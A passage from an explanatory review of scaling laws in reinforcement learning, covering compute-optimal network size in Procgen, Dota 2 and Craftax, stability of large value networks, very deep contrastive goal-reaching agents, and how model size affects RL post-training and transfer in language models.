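The estimated exponent affects how large developers make their models. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, describe how language-model developers first favoured much larger models, until a 2022 study showed that many of these had trained on too little text. The estimated exponent for language fell from about 0.73 to 0.50.

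### Using compute to measure performance

An agent's return rarely improves smoothly enough to fit such a law. In StarPilot, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill in aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little additional skill.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman addressed this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* by replacing the return with "intrinsic performance", the least compute needed to train a network of any size in the same family to a given return. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10¹⁷ FLOPs of training, every policy that averages 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁷, however much compute its own training used.

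Intrinsic performance I approximately followed this law:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps the agent plays, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the agent plays more steps. When the second term is much larger than the first, enlarging the network hardly helps. On hard StarPilot levels, the fitted law implies that an infinitely wide network would still need about half as many steps as the largest one tested to reach the same return.

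The law also gives the exponent for the compute-optimal size:

x = 1 / (1 + α_N/α_E)

For easy StarPilot levels, α_N is 0.318 and α_E is 0.604, so x is about 0.65.

### The best sizes in different environments

Hilton and colleagues tested the law on three Procgen games, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a task in which the agent identifies handwritten digits.

| Environment | What they varied | Exponent x |
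|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot | Width of IMPALA-CNN, from 1/64 to 8 times the default parameters | 0.40–0.65 |
| Dota 2 | Width of a network with memory, from 8 to 4,096 units | about 0.76 |
| Handwritten digits | Width of a small convolutional network, from 1/64 to 8 times the default parameters | 0.66–0.80 |

On CoinRun, using ten times the compute, with the best model size for each compute budget, cut the ratio of failed to successful episodes by roughly 60% to 67%. Changing the depth of the Procgen networks instead of their width gave similar scaling laws, though with more noise.

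The exponents are uncertain. When the researchers fitted CoinRun's failure ratio directly instead of intrinsic performance, x rose from 0.46 to 0.53 on easy levels. They also treated snapshots of long runs as complete short runs, which can bias the estimates because a short run may need its own learning-rate schedule. They say careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere, but call their evidence inconclusive.

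The differences in training needed are too large for these problems to explain. To make the best use of compute, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task. One likely reason is delayed reward. In the digit task, the researchers made the algorithm credit each reward to a longer stretch of earlier actions, although only the latest action mattered. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the length of that stretch. If every network needs more experience, a fixed compute budget leaves less room for a larger network.

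The images in the digit experiment repeated, so its results don't strictly belong to the case where the agent never sees the same thing twice. The agent trained for about 33.5 million steps on a standard set of 60,000 images, seeing each one about 560 times. Memorising individual digits could have contributed to the scores, because the researchers measured accuracy on those same images.

### Predicting larger runs on StarPilot and Craftax

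In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues tested whether scaling laws fitted to small runs could predict the results of much larger ones. They used A2C, an actor-critic method closely related to the A3C used in the maze experiments, on StarPilot and Craftax. Craftax (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, *Craftax*, 2024) is a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through nine procedurally generated floors. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each of 65 achievements in an episode.

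The team first tuned batch size and learning rate, trying seven values of each on four sizes of network at each of seven budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The best batch size grew with the budget, while the best learning rate hardly changed.

They then compared four to eleven widths at each of six compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOPs, with depth fixed and ten runs per width. The StarPilot networks had 4 to 40 channels in their first layer, compared with 16 in the standard IMPALA-CNN. In Craftax, the agent's memory layer had 80 to 768 units. Wider networks trained for fewer steps, so that all networks at a given budget used the same compute. The researchers fitted a curve to performance against size at each budget and took the size at its peak as the best. They measured size in FLOPs per step of experience rather than number of weights, because a convolutional layer uses each weight many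 times.

Networks of all widths at a given budget shared one learning rate and batch size. If wider networks needed a lower learning rate, as Hilton and colleagues found, the shared rate could have shifted the peaks towards narrower networks.

### Elo ratings instead of returns

Zheng and colleagues measured performance with a version of the Elo ratings used in chess. They reserved 1,024 levels for evaluation and compared every pair of agents on each one. The agent with the higher return won the level, and a tie counted as half a win. A lead of 100 rating points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and random play is rated zero.

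Ratings rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 241 points per tenfold increase on StarPilot and 224 on Craftax. At those rates, an agent of the best size for its compute should beat one trained with a tenth as much on about 80% of StarPilot levels and 78% of Craftax levels.

Returns were harder to predict than Elo ratings because the game's designers choose the size of each reward. In Craftax, a basic achievement is worth 1 point and a very advanced one is worth 8, so the return can climb unevenly as the agent learns new skills. A law based on average return fitted the smaller budgets well on StarPilot but extrapolated poorly, and on Craftax it didn't fit even the smaller budgets. Elo depends only on which agent did better. Its disadvantage is that a rating describes an agent only relative to the others in the comparison and doesn't directly measure how well it performs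 the task.

The researchers fitted the laws for size and rating to budgets up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs and checked them at larger budgets. For the largest budget, they trained only one network size per game, which they chose using the fitted law.

| Measurement | StarPilot, predicted | StarPilot, measured | Craftax, predicted | Craftax, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best size at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, in millions of FLOPs per step | 485 | 369 | 27.3 | 26.5 |
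| Rating at 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1,152 | 1,111 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Rating at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1,393 | 1,312 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The best network size grew as compute to the power of 0.44 on StarPilot and 0.43 on Craftax. With ten times the compute, the best network therefore uses about 2.7 times as much computation per step and trains for about 3.7 times as many steps. Small errors in size mattered little. The predicted StarPilot network was 31% too large, but its rating was only 8 points below the best.

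At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 100 times the largest budget used for fitting, both agents fell about 80 points short of their predicted ratings, equivalent to an error of 11 percentage points in win rate. On Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only 98 points instead of 224. The law may flatten at large budgets, or the extrapolated model size and training settings may have been wrong for such a long run.

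### The Craftax record

The largest Craftax agent earned 54.0% of the maximum reward, a record. Zheng and colleagues report 20.6% for the previous best published agent, while *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports 18% for that agent and describes the game as unsolved.

Network size accounts for an unknown share of this improvement, because the new agent also played for 135 billion steps and the earlier one for only 4 billion. Both exceeded the 1 billion steps allowed in the game's standard challenge, a limit that Matthews and colleagues equate to more than six years of continuous human play. The record does show what a simple algorithm can achieve with a large, well-divided budget.

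### When the smaller network pulled ahead

The best network size on Craftax did not always grow with the compute budget. Of the two sizes compared, the larger did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again at 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were replacing one skill with another. On most floors, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies before it can descend, but the way off the first floor is always open. Agents first learned to fight, which is easier than finding the entrance to the dungeon below. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, they had learned to reach the dungeon but had largely stopped fighting on the way, although fighting still earned rewards. A network that drops one skill to learn another needs little extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from training on more data for the same compute.

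The agents' success rates for individual achievements fit this account. The proposed effect resembles ray interference, a problem in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. The researchers did not test the explanation by changing the game's rules, for instance by locking the first door. They conclude that scaling laws may not exist for every environment, and that a smooth overall trend can hide reversals like this one.

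### Equal steps and equal compute

Experiments that train every network for the same number of steps give larger networks more compute. Both Procgen comparisons, with 500 levels and with unlimited levels, did this. The widest network used about 16 times as much compute per step as the narrowest, so the narrowest could have trained for about 3.2 billion steps with the compute that the widest used in 200 million. The narrowest network's score after that much training is unknown.

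The constants that Hilton and colleagues fitted suggest that the compute-optimal network size varies by game. For a run of 200 million steps on easy levels, they imply about 185,000 parameters on CoinRun and 7.2 million on StarPilot. The default design had 1.24 million, because it used separate networks for the actor and the critic. With the same compute as the default, a larger network trained for fewer steps would have done better on StarPilot, as would a smaller one trained for longer on CoinRun.

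DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team compared networks of different sizes at equal training steps and at equal compute in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agents learned to solve new tasks in a simulated 3D world within a few attempts, without any change to their weights. The part of the network that serves as memory had between 6 million and 265 million parameters. After 75 billion steps of training, larger networks did better on held-out tasks. With total compute held equal, performance peaked at 57 million parameters and then fell. With that much compute, the smallest network could train for 97 billion steps, the 57-million-parameter network for 23 billion, and the largest for only 5 billion.

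Larger networks did better when the team counted only the compute for updating the network, not for playing, though their advantage was smaller than at equal steps. Playing took 37 times as much compute per frame with the largest network as with the smallest, while updating took only four times as much. The team suspects that playing needed so much compute because of inefficient code, in which case the peak at 57 million parameters partly reflects their software.

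The fairer comparison depends on what experience costs. Hilton and colleagues express the total cost as

cost ∝ (N + N_e) × E

where N_e is the cost of simulating one step, expressed as the size of a network that would cost the same to run. If N_e is 1 million, replacing a network of 100,000 parameters with one of 1 million raises the cost per step from 1.1 million to 2 million. The network is ten times as large, but each step costs only 1.8 times as much. With a slow simulator or a real robot, comparing networks at equal steps is therefore close to comparing them at equal cost. Value-based methods add another choice, since they can also spend compute on more updates per step, as in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*.

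### What the laws leave out when levels are few

Neither scaling-law study shows how model size affects a policy that can benefit from memorising its training levels. Hilton and colleagues mention no limit on the number of Procgen training levels and report no scores on separate test levels. Zheng and colleagues mention no limit for either of their procedurally generated games. They evaluate agents on held-out levels but report no experiment with a small, fixed set of training levels.

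Their formulas include the number of steps of experience but not the number of levels. With 200 training levels, an agent can keep adding steps without seeing a new level, and its training and test scores can diverge. The model size that gives the best training score for a given budget may then differ from the size that gives the best test score. Repeating the comparison of widths at equal compute with 200, 1,000 and 10,000 levels would show whether the best size for new levels depends on the number of training levels.

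Replaying levels is roughly like repeating text when training a language model. According to Sengupta and colleagues, training on the same text up to four times works well, but the benefit of further repetition disappears after about 16 passes. The agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels replayed each level far more than 16 times. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because an agent can still get new experience from a familiar level by acting differently.

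The closest evidence on how model size interacts with task variety comes from the Adaptive Agents Team, which trained networks of 23 million and 75 million parameters on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. The larger pool improved both networks' scores but helped the larger network more, which the team takes as a sign that large models are more prone to overfit a small pool. They ran each setting only once. Even in the smaller pool, most tasks could not have repeated often, because 25 billion training steps make up only about 40 million episodes at an average of roughly 650 steps each. However, that pool combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, so each world would have appeared about 10,000 times. Any overfitting was probably to these recurring worlds and games.

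In another experiment, the team replaced the varied worlds with a single empty room but kept a similar number of tasks by changing the objects' starting positions. Beyond 42 million parameters, larger networks did worse on held-out tasks, even with the same number of training steps. In the varied worlds, performance kept improving up to 75 million parameters, the largest size in that comparison. The networks in the two settings learned from different teacher networks early in training, which could explain part of the difference.

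## Deep and wide value networks, and a test on distant goals

The StarPilot and Craftax agents learned from fresh experience, and larger networks generally did best as compute increased. In methods that train a value network on stored experience, a larger network often made the agent worse, even on its training task. Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2021), in *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding capacity alone did not improve performance, and linked this to unstable training. Networks for simulated robots stayed small, usually two to five layers deep, according to Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*.

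Memorising levels does not explain these failures, because the networks did badly even in training. They had failed to learn.

### Targets that move with the network

A value network learns from targets that include its own discounted prediction for the next state. In a standard example of how this can go wrong, a network has a single weight w and predicts a value of w for one state and 2w for the next. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero. With γ = 0.99 and w = 1, the first prediction is 1 and its target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Training raises w to 1.98, but this also raises the target to 3.92. If training keeps repeating this update, the predictions grow without limit. With a separate weight for each state, the first prediction would rise to 1.98 and stay there until the second one changed.

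Most value-based methods compute the targets with an older copy of the network, which slows this feedback but does not remove it. A larger network can make the feedback worse if it is trained with a learning rate that suits a smaller one.

Unstable training can also damage the network. A large update can make a ReLU unit output zero for every input. No gradient then passes through the unit, so it stops learning. In deep networks, the gradient can also shrink as it passes back through the layers, as it did in the deep tanh networks. If each of 64 layers shrinks it by 10%, only about 0.1% of it reaches the first layer.

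In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) found that networks trained on a series of changing targets gradually lost the ability to fit new ones. The effect was strongest in smaller networks, so capacity loss cannot by itself explain why larger ones did worse.

### Normalisation, sparsity and training on many tasks

Two designs from 2024, BRO ("Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic") and SimBa, made large critics much easier to train. Both use residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer to stop it growing or shrinking too much. SimbaV2, a later version of SimBa, also keeps each set of weights at a fixed length.

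These designs gain mainly from width. Wang and colleagues note that BRO and SimBa both use only four layers because their designers saw limited gains from adding more. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different critic, whose layers narrow and then widen. Across 13 simulated robot tasks, a shallower version did worse than the standard one, and a deeper version did hardly any better than the standard one.

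Other remedies reduce the number of values that training adjusts. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which a one-time removal of randomly chosen weights reduced interference between gradients and helped large networks keep learning. The paper's own method restricts training to low-rank changes in the critic's weights, which involve far fewer values than the full weight matrices. This lowered the critic's training error and improved performance. A wide network may therefore be useful even when training cannot adjust all its weights freely.

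Training on many tasks at once can also make large value networks worthwhile. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Q-learning on diverse multi-task data both scales and generalizes*, trained single networks of up to 80 million parameters on recorded play from 40 Atari games, and the larger networks performed better. They also used residual networks, normalised features and a classification loss, which may have contributed to the improvement along with the variety of games.

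The usual benchmarks for BRO and SimBa have no separate test levels, so higher scores on them say little about generalisation.

### Overfitting to stored experience

Many value-based methods store past transitions (state, action, reward and next state) and train on random batches of them. A critic can overfit by having low error on the stored transitions but high error on others from the same task. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* measured this by comparing the critic's error on stored transitions with its error on held-out ones. Both sets came from the same distribution, so this overfitting differs from failing on new levels.

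The researchers trained BRO and SimbaV2 critics with widths of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units. A 4,096-by-4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights, 256 times as many as a 256-by-256 layer. They also varied the batch size from 4 to 4,096 transitions and the number of updates per step of new experience from one to eight.

Small networks overfitted more. On a crawling task for a simulated humanoid robot, wider critics had lower errors on both stored and held-out transitions. Larger batches generally reduced the error on stored transitions at every width, but at widths of 256 and 512 the held-out error levelled off or rose as the batches grew. Wider networks could use much larger batches before this happened. The errors showed no sign of a peak at one width like that in the double-descent experiments on value prediction, although the tested widths doubled each time and could have missed a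 narrow peak.

The researchers' explanation resembles the one-weight example. A small network has to use the same features for many states, so fitting one batch of targets also changes its predictions for other states, and therefore their targets. Large batches make each update less noisy, so the network moves more directly towards poor targets. A larger network can keep its predictions for different states more separate.

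To test this, they trained a second, passive critic to match the main critic's targets without influencing the agent or the targets. When the main critic was narrow, even a wide passive critic had a high held-out error. When the main critic had 2,048 units, passive critics with only 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets well. The quality of the targets mattered more than the size of the network fitting them, which is good evidence that the small critics' main problem was not memorising individual transitions.

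A fitted formula gives the largest batch size B that a critic of size N can use before its held-out error starts to rise:

B = a / (σ^α × (1 + b × N^(−β)))

Here σ is the number of updates per step of new experience, and a, b, α and β are positive constants that depend on the task. The best batch size grows with the network, approaching a limit in very large networks, and shrinks as updates become more frequent. With eight updates per step, it varied about 40-fold across network sizes.

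Comparing widths at a single batch size can therefore put some networks at a disadvantage. The penalty is moderate. Agents needed about 30% more experience to reach the same score when their batches were 8 to 16 times larger than the formula recommends, and about 52% more when their batches were 8 to 16 times too small.

### Learning to reach goals by classification

Wang and colleagues made networks much deeper by using contrastive reinforcement learning, a method that does not learn from its own predictions. The agent receives a goal, such as a position in a maze, but no rewards. It uses records of its own journeys to learn which actions lead to which later states.

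The critic consists of two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers, and the other does the same for a goal. Training brings the two lists closer together if the agent later reached that goal on the same journey, and pushes them apart if the goal came from a different journey. For each state and action, the critic has to pick the right goal from all those in the batch, and the probability it gives to that goal is

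p = e^(−d) / Σⱼ e^(−dⱼ)

where d is the distance to the right goal and the sum covers the distances dⱼ to every goal in the batch. If the right goal is at a distance of 1 and two wrong ones are at 3 and 4, the critic gives the right one a probability of 84%. Wang and colleagues used batches of 512, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. The actor learns to choose actions that bring the agent's list close to that of its goal.

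The correct label comes from a recorded trajectory, so it does not change when the critic does. Wang and colleagues emphasise another difference, that classification may be more stable than predicting a numerical value. Their results do not show which difference matters more.

Each network consists of four-layer residual blocks, and its stated depth is the total number of layers in those blocks. The actor and both parts of the critic have the same depth, so a 64-layer agent has three 64-layer networks.

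### Gains and thresholds by depth

The main experiments covered ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
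| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

Depth helped on every task, but the largest relative gains were on tasks where shallow networks scored almost nothing. In Humanoid Big Maze, the 64-layer agent scored about a thousand times as much as the four-layer one but spent only 6% of its time near the goal. The gain on the basic Humanoid task is more impressive, with time near the goal rising from about 1% to 65%.

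Scores often jumped at a particular depth, such as eight layers in Ant Big Maze. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal when trained with four layers, but walked upright with 16. In Humanoid U-Maze, where a wall blocks the direct route, agents with 64 layers struggled and fell, while some with 256 learned to vault over the wall. Performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the actor was held to 512 in that case because its training became unstable at the full depth. Training in this maze took about 3 hours with four layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

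Some of these jumps may depend on how performance is scored. A humanoid that gradually improves its balance scores almost nothing until it can stay near the goal. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) tested a different classification method, which predicts when the agent will reach its goal. In one version, the humanoid's success rate rose from below 40% with four layers to 100% with 32, but its time near the goal stayed negligible at every depth because it lunged at the target and fell over. Time near the goal rose with depth only after the researchers changed the training objective to reward staying there.

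The benefit of depth also depended on the learning method and the data. Wang and colleagues found that SAC, a standard actor-critic method that learns from its own value predictions, gained nothing from more than four layers. When contrastive learning used only recorded data, increasing depth from four to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three tasks and slightly improved it in the third.

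### Better data and better learning

A deeper agent may do better because it explores more or because it learns more from the same experience. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by having one agent, the collector, gather all the data. A deep network and a shallow one then learned from that data without acting in the environment.

With a 32-layer collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments tested. With a four-layer collector, both learners did badly. Deep networks therefore learned more from good data but could not make up for poor exploration. The result with the four-layer collector fits the finding by Mastikhina and colleagues that small actors limited their critics' learning by collecting poorer data.

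The critics' predictions also differed in Ant U4-Maze, where the ant has to start by moving away from its goal to get round a wall. The four-layer critic's values seemed to depend on straight-line distance to the goal. The 64-layer critic gave higher values along the actual route.

### Goals farther away than in training

In the standard version of Ant U-Maze, the training goals include those used to evaluate the agent, so the score does not measure generalisation to new goals. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the agent only on start and goal pairs up to 3 units apart, then tested it on the three farthest goals, on the other side of the wall. The nearest of these was 4 units from the start, and reaching the farthest meant crossing the maze's 6-unit span.

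| Depth | Results on the distant goals |
|---|---|
| 4 layers | Solved only the nearest goal |
| 16 layers | Moderate success |
| 64 layers | Best results, sometimes reaching the farthest goal |

This is an out-of-distribution test because every test journey is longer than the journeys set in training. The agent has to combine short journeys it has learned into a longer one, which is called stitching. The maze, the robot and the physics stay the same, so the results don't show whether depth helps in a new maze.

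The test is also small, with one maze, three goals and three depths. The 64-layer network succeeded only occasionally on the farthest goal, and Wang and colleagues describe the stitching as partial.

Part of the difference could come from how well each network learned to control the ant, rather than how well it generalised. A shallow network that controlled the ant poorly would fail on distant goals even if it generalised perfectly. Comparing each network's success on distant goals with its success on goals up to 3 units away would help separate the two effects.

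Exploration is another possible explanation. The 3-unit limit applies to the starts and goals the experimenters set, but contrastive learning also treats the states an agent reaches as goals. If an agent wandered more than 3 units during an episode, its critic could learn about longer journeys. Deeper agents explore more, so they may have had more of this experience. A stricter test would train networks of different depths on the same recorded journeys, with every pair of states more than 3 units apart removed.

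The test also doesn't separate depth from parameter count, because the 64-layer networks have many more weights. In *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, an article for Princeton, d'Oleire Uquillas reports that depth improved performance much more than width for the same number of parameters. Including wide, shallow networks in the distant-goal test would show whether the same holds there.

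### New combinations of familiar tasks

A second experiment on stitching supports the idea that larger networks help. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) used a grid world where an agent carries boxes to targets. Two of the researchers also worked on the 1,000-layer study.

In training, one of the three boxes always started on its target, so the agent had to move only two. In the test, it had to move all three. The agent had seen every arrangement of boxes, but never that combination of start and goal.

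The small critics had two hidden layers of 256 units, while the large ones had eight layers of 1,024 units and over 100 times as many weights between hidden layers. The larger critics narrowed the gap between training and test success, both for methods that learn from their own predictions and for those that learn from recorded outcomes. Because the experiment compares training and test success directly, it is better evidence about generalisation than the maze test. However, size was not the only change, because the large critics also had residual connections and a different activation function.

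The comparison of sizes also used an easier test, a new task the agent could solve without leaving familiar states. In a harder test, agents learned to carry boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to carry them to the opposite quarter. DQN with small critics almost always succeeded with one box but never with four. It often moved one box ahead of the others, which created an arrangement it had never seen. Bortkiewicz and colleagues did not try the larger critics on this task.

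### Depth in later experiments

*ANCRe* (2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' training with 16-layer and 64-layer networks on four tasks, then let the networks learn which earlier blocks should feed into each later one. With these learned connections, a 16-layer network could match or beat an ordinary 64-layer one, which suggests that the ordinary residual networks were making poor use of their extra layers.

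*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trained the critic on sequences of three actions instead of single actions. On Ant Hardest Maze, a two-layer network trained this way did about as well as a standard 16-layer one. Depth still helped on the Humanoid task, and the advantage of action sequences persisted there as the networks grew deeper.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues tested how well deep networks handle much longer journeys. They enlarged Ant Big Maze to four times its usual length and width. They then retrained the agents there on a billion steps of experience, so the experiment tested learning rather than generalisation. Deep networks trained with contrastive learning succeeded less than 30% of the time, while the team's own method, with 32 layers, stayed above 80%. Depth alone therefore seems unlikely to solve long-distance navigation.

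## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Some of today's largest policies are language models with a trillion parameters, more than a million times as many as the standard Procgen network. Larger language models also score higher on new problems after reinforcement learning. It is harder to tell how much of that advantage comes from the reinforcement learning, because these models learn from a vast amount of text before it starts.

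### Rewards that a program can check

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The question and the text so far are the observation, each token is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then give it tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or code that must pass tests. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

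Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training method. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question, so it has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably.

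GRPO has no critic and uses the group's mean reward in place of a critic's prediction. This removes one source of memorisation found in Procgen, where the critic recognises individual levels.

### The head start from pretraining

A Procgen network starts from random weights, so it owes all its skill to reinforcement learning. A larger language model usually starts with more knowledge than a smaller one, and a higher test score after training may simply reflect that head start. A more useful measure is the gain over the starting model:

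gain = score after reinforcement learning − score before it

Researchers need to measure this gain both on the kind of task used in training and on other kinds. For example, training on maths might raise a small model's score from 20 to 35 in maths and from 30 to 32 in law, and a large model's from 50 to 65 and from 60 to 62. The large model would finish 30 points ahead in both subjects, but each model would have gained 15 points in maths and only 2 in law, so the training would have transferred equally little to law in both.

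### 104 billion parameters against one trillion

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters under the same settings. They started from pretrained models and used no human-written solutions. The smaller model activates 7.4 billion parameters for each token, and the larger activates 63 billion.

The table gives their scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each score is the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over 64 runs. The last two rows cover a later step, distillation, in which the researchers retrained each pretrained model on shortened solutions from a model already trained by reinforcement learning.

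| Model | Reinforcement learning steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion | 5,200 | 71.72 | 63.54 |
| 1 trillion | 3,600 | 89.06 | 83.28 |
| 104 billion, distilled | – | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| 1 trillion, distilled | – | 92.3 | 87.3 |

The larger model led by 17 to 20 points after fewer steps, although it used about eight times as much computation per token. Tang and colleagues' scores only partly support their report that its lead widened on harder tests. Across six competitions, the lead ranged from about 16 to 21 points and was smallest on the one where both models did worst.

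The paper gives no scores for the two models before reinforcement learning, so the gains are unknown. The results are good evidence that the larger model ended up better at maths, but all the tests are in maths, so they provide no evidence about transfer to other subjects.

Distillation cut the smaller model's deficit on AIME 2024 from about 17 points to 6. The 104-billion-parameter model therefore had enough capacity for much of the missing skill but had not learned it through its own trial and error, much like the small actors in the robot experiments.

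Tang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts solves a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. This measure rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. The researchers conclude that training first uncovers abilities that pretraining left dormant and then makes them reliable. They consider pretrained knowledge an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

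If they are right, subtracting the starting score removes only part of a larger model's advantage from pretraining. The larger model may gain more because pretraining gave it more abilities that it did not show at the start, even if it generalises no better from the new training.

### Gains in mathematics across one family

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled comparison of model sizes in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used GRPO to train seven Qwen2.5 models, which share one architecture and range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. The table shows the percentage of 500 held-out problems that five of the models solved after training. The last column gives an estimate of how many percentage points training could eventually add, from a curve fitted to the first 30% of each run.

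| Parameters | Score after training | Fitted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 18.2 | 7.3 |
| 7 billion | 33.8 | 18.8 |
| 14 billion | 45.0 | 25.2 |
| 32 billion | 54.0 | 32.8 |
| 72 billion | 60.7 | 30.8 |

Among models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones gained more from reinforcement learning, so their higher final scores were not due only to higher starting scores. The largest model finished 6.7 points above the next largest, but its fitted gain was 2 points smaller, so its lead probably came from pretraining.

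The comparison looks slightly different if it counts the share of failures that training removes. Tan and colleagues found that the failure rate fell roughly as a power of the amount of training data D:

failure rate ∝ D^(−k), where k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, and K and N₀ are fitted constants. One fit gives K = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion. With these values, ten times as much data cuts the failure rate by about 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 22% for the 32-billion and 26% for the 72-billion. Larger models learned more from the same data, but with diminishing returns. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

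The models also improved on maths tests from other sources, ranging from school word problems to AIME, so they had not merely memorised the training problems. When the researchers reused a small set of problems while keeping the total amount of training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times caused clear overfitting. Repeating this test at every model size would show whether larger models overfit sooner.

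### Gains on untrained subjects

Tan and colleagues found that the larger models' additional gains in mathematics largely did not carry over to other subjects. Scores in coding and science stayed almost flat during training at every model size. On logic puzzles, the larger models got worse, most noticeably the 14-billion-parameter ones. These tests had only 164 to 200 questions each, so they could have missed small gains.

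In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found no clear improvement in transfer as models got larger. They compared 18 publicly available models with the models these were trained from, using 16 tests of maths, code and knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three families with several sizes. It omits a pair of finance models because the two sizes started from different model families.

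| Family and training subject | Parameters | Trained subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder, code | 1.5 billion | +4.6 | +4.0 |
| DeepCoder, code | 14 billion | −1.9 | −5.7 |
| OREAL, maths | 7 billion | −0.4 | +8.4 |
| OREAL, maths | 32 billion | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| AZR-Coder, code | 3 billion | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| AZR-Coder, code | 7 billion | +30.1 | −23.3 or −38.8 |
| AZR-Coder, code | 14 billion | +25.0 | +24.3 |

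Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models overfit more to the subject they trained on. The results support this only weakly, since the larger DeepCoder lost accuracy in its own subject too and the larger OREAL model hardly changed. The paper gives two different figures for the 7-billion-parameter AZR-Coder on other subjects.

The largest gains may come from learning to answer in the right format rather than from better reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter AZR-Coder scored 7.6% on a medical test with three possible answers, where guessing would score about 33%. It scored 5.6% on a maths test where the 3-billion-parameter version scored 41.2%. The starting model was probably failing to give answers in a form that the scoring program could read. After training on code, its medical score rose to 63.2%. Learning the right format would improve scores in every subject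 and look like broad transfer. A fair comparison of gains needs starting models that already answer in a usable form.

Transfer also depends on the subjects and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on open-ended chat prompts, using a reward model (a network that scores answers), improved maths and coding nearly as much as training on maths did. Improving open-ended answers also required a reward model, and checking maths answers was not enough. The pattern was similar across model sizes, including Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Since chat training improved maths this much, much of the gain probably comes from drawing out abilities the models already had.

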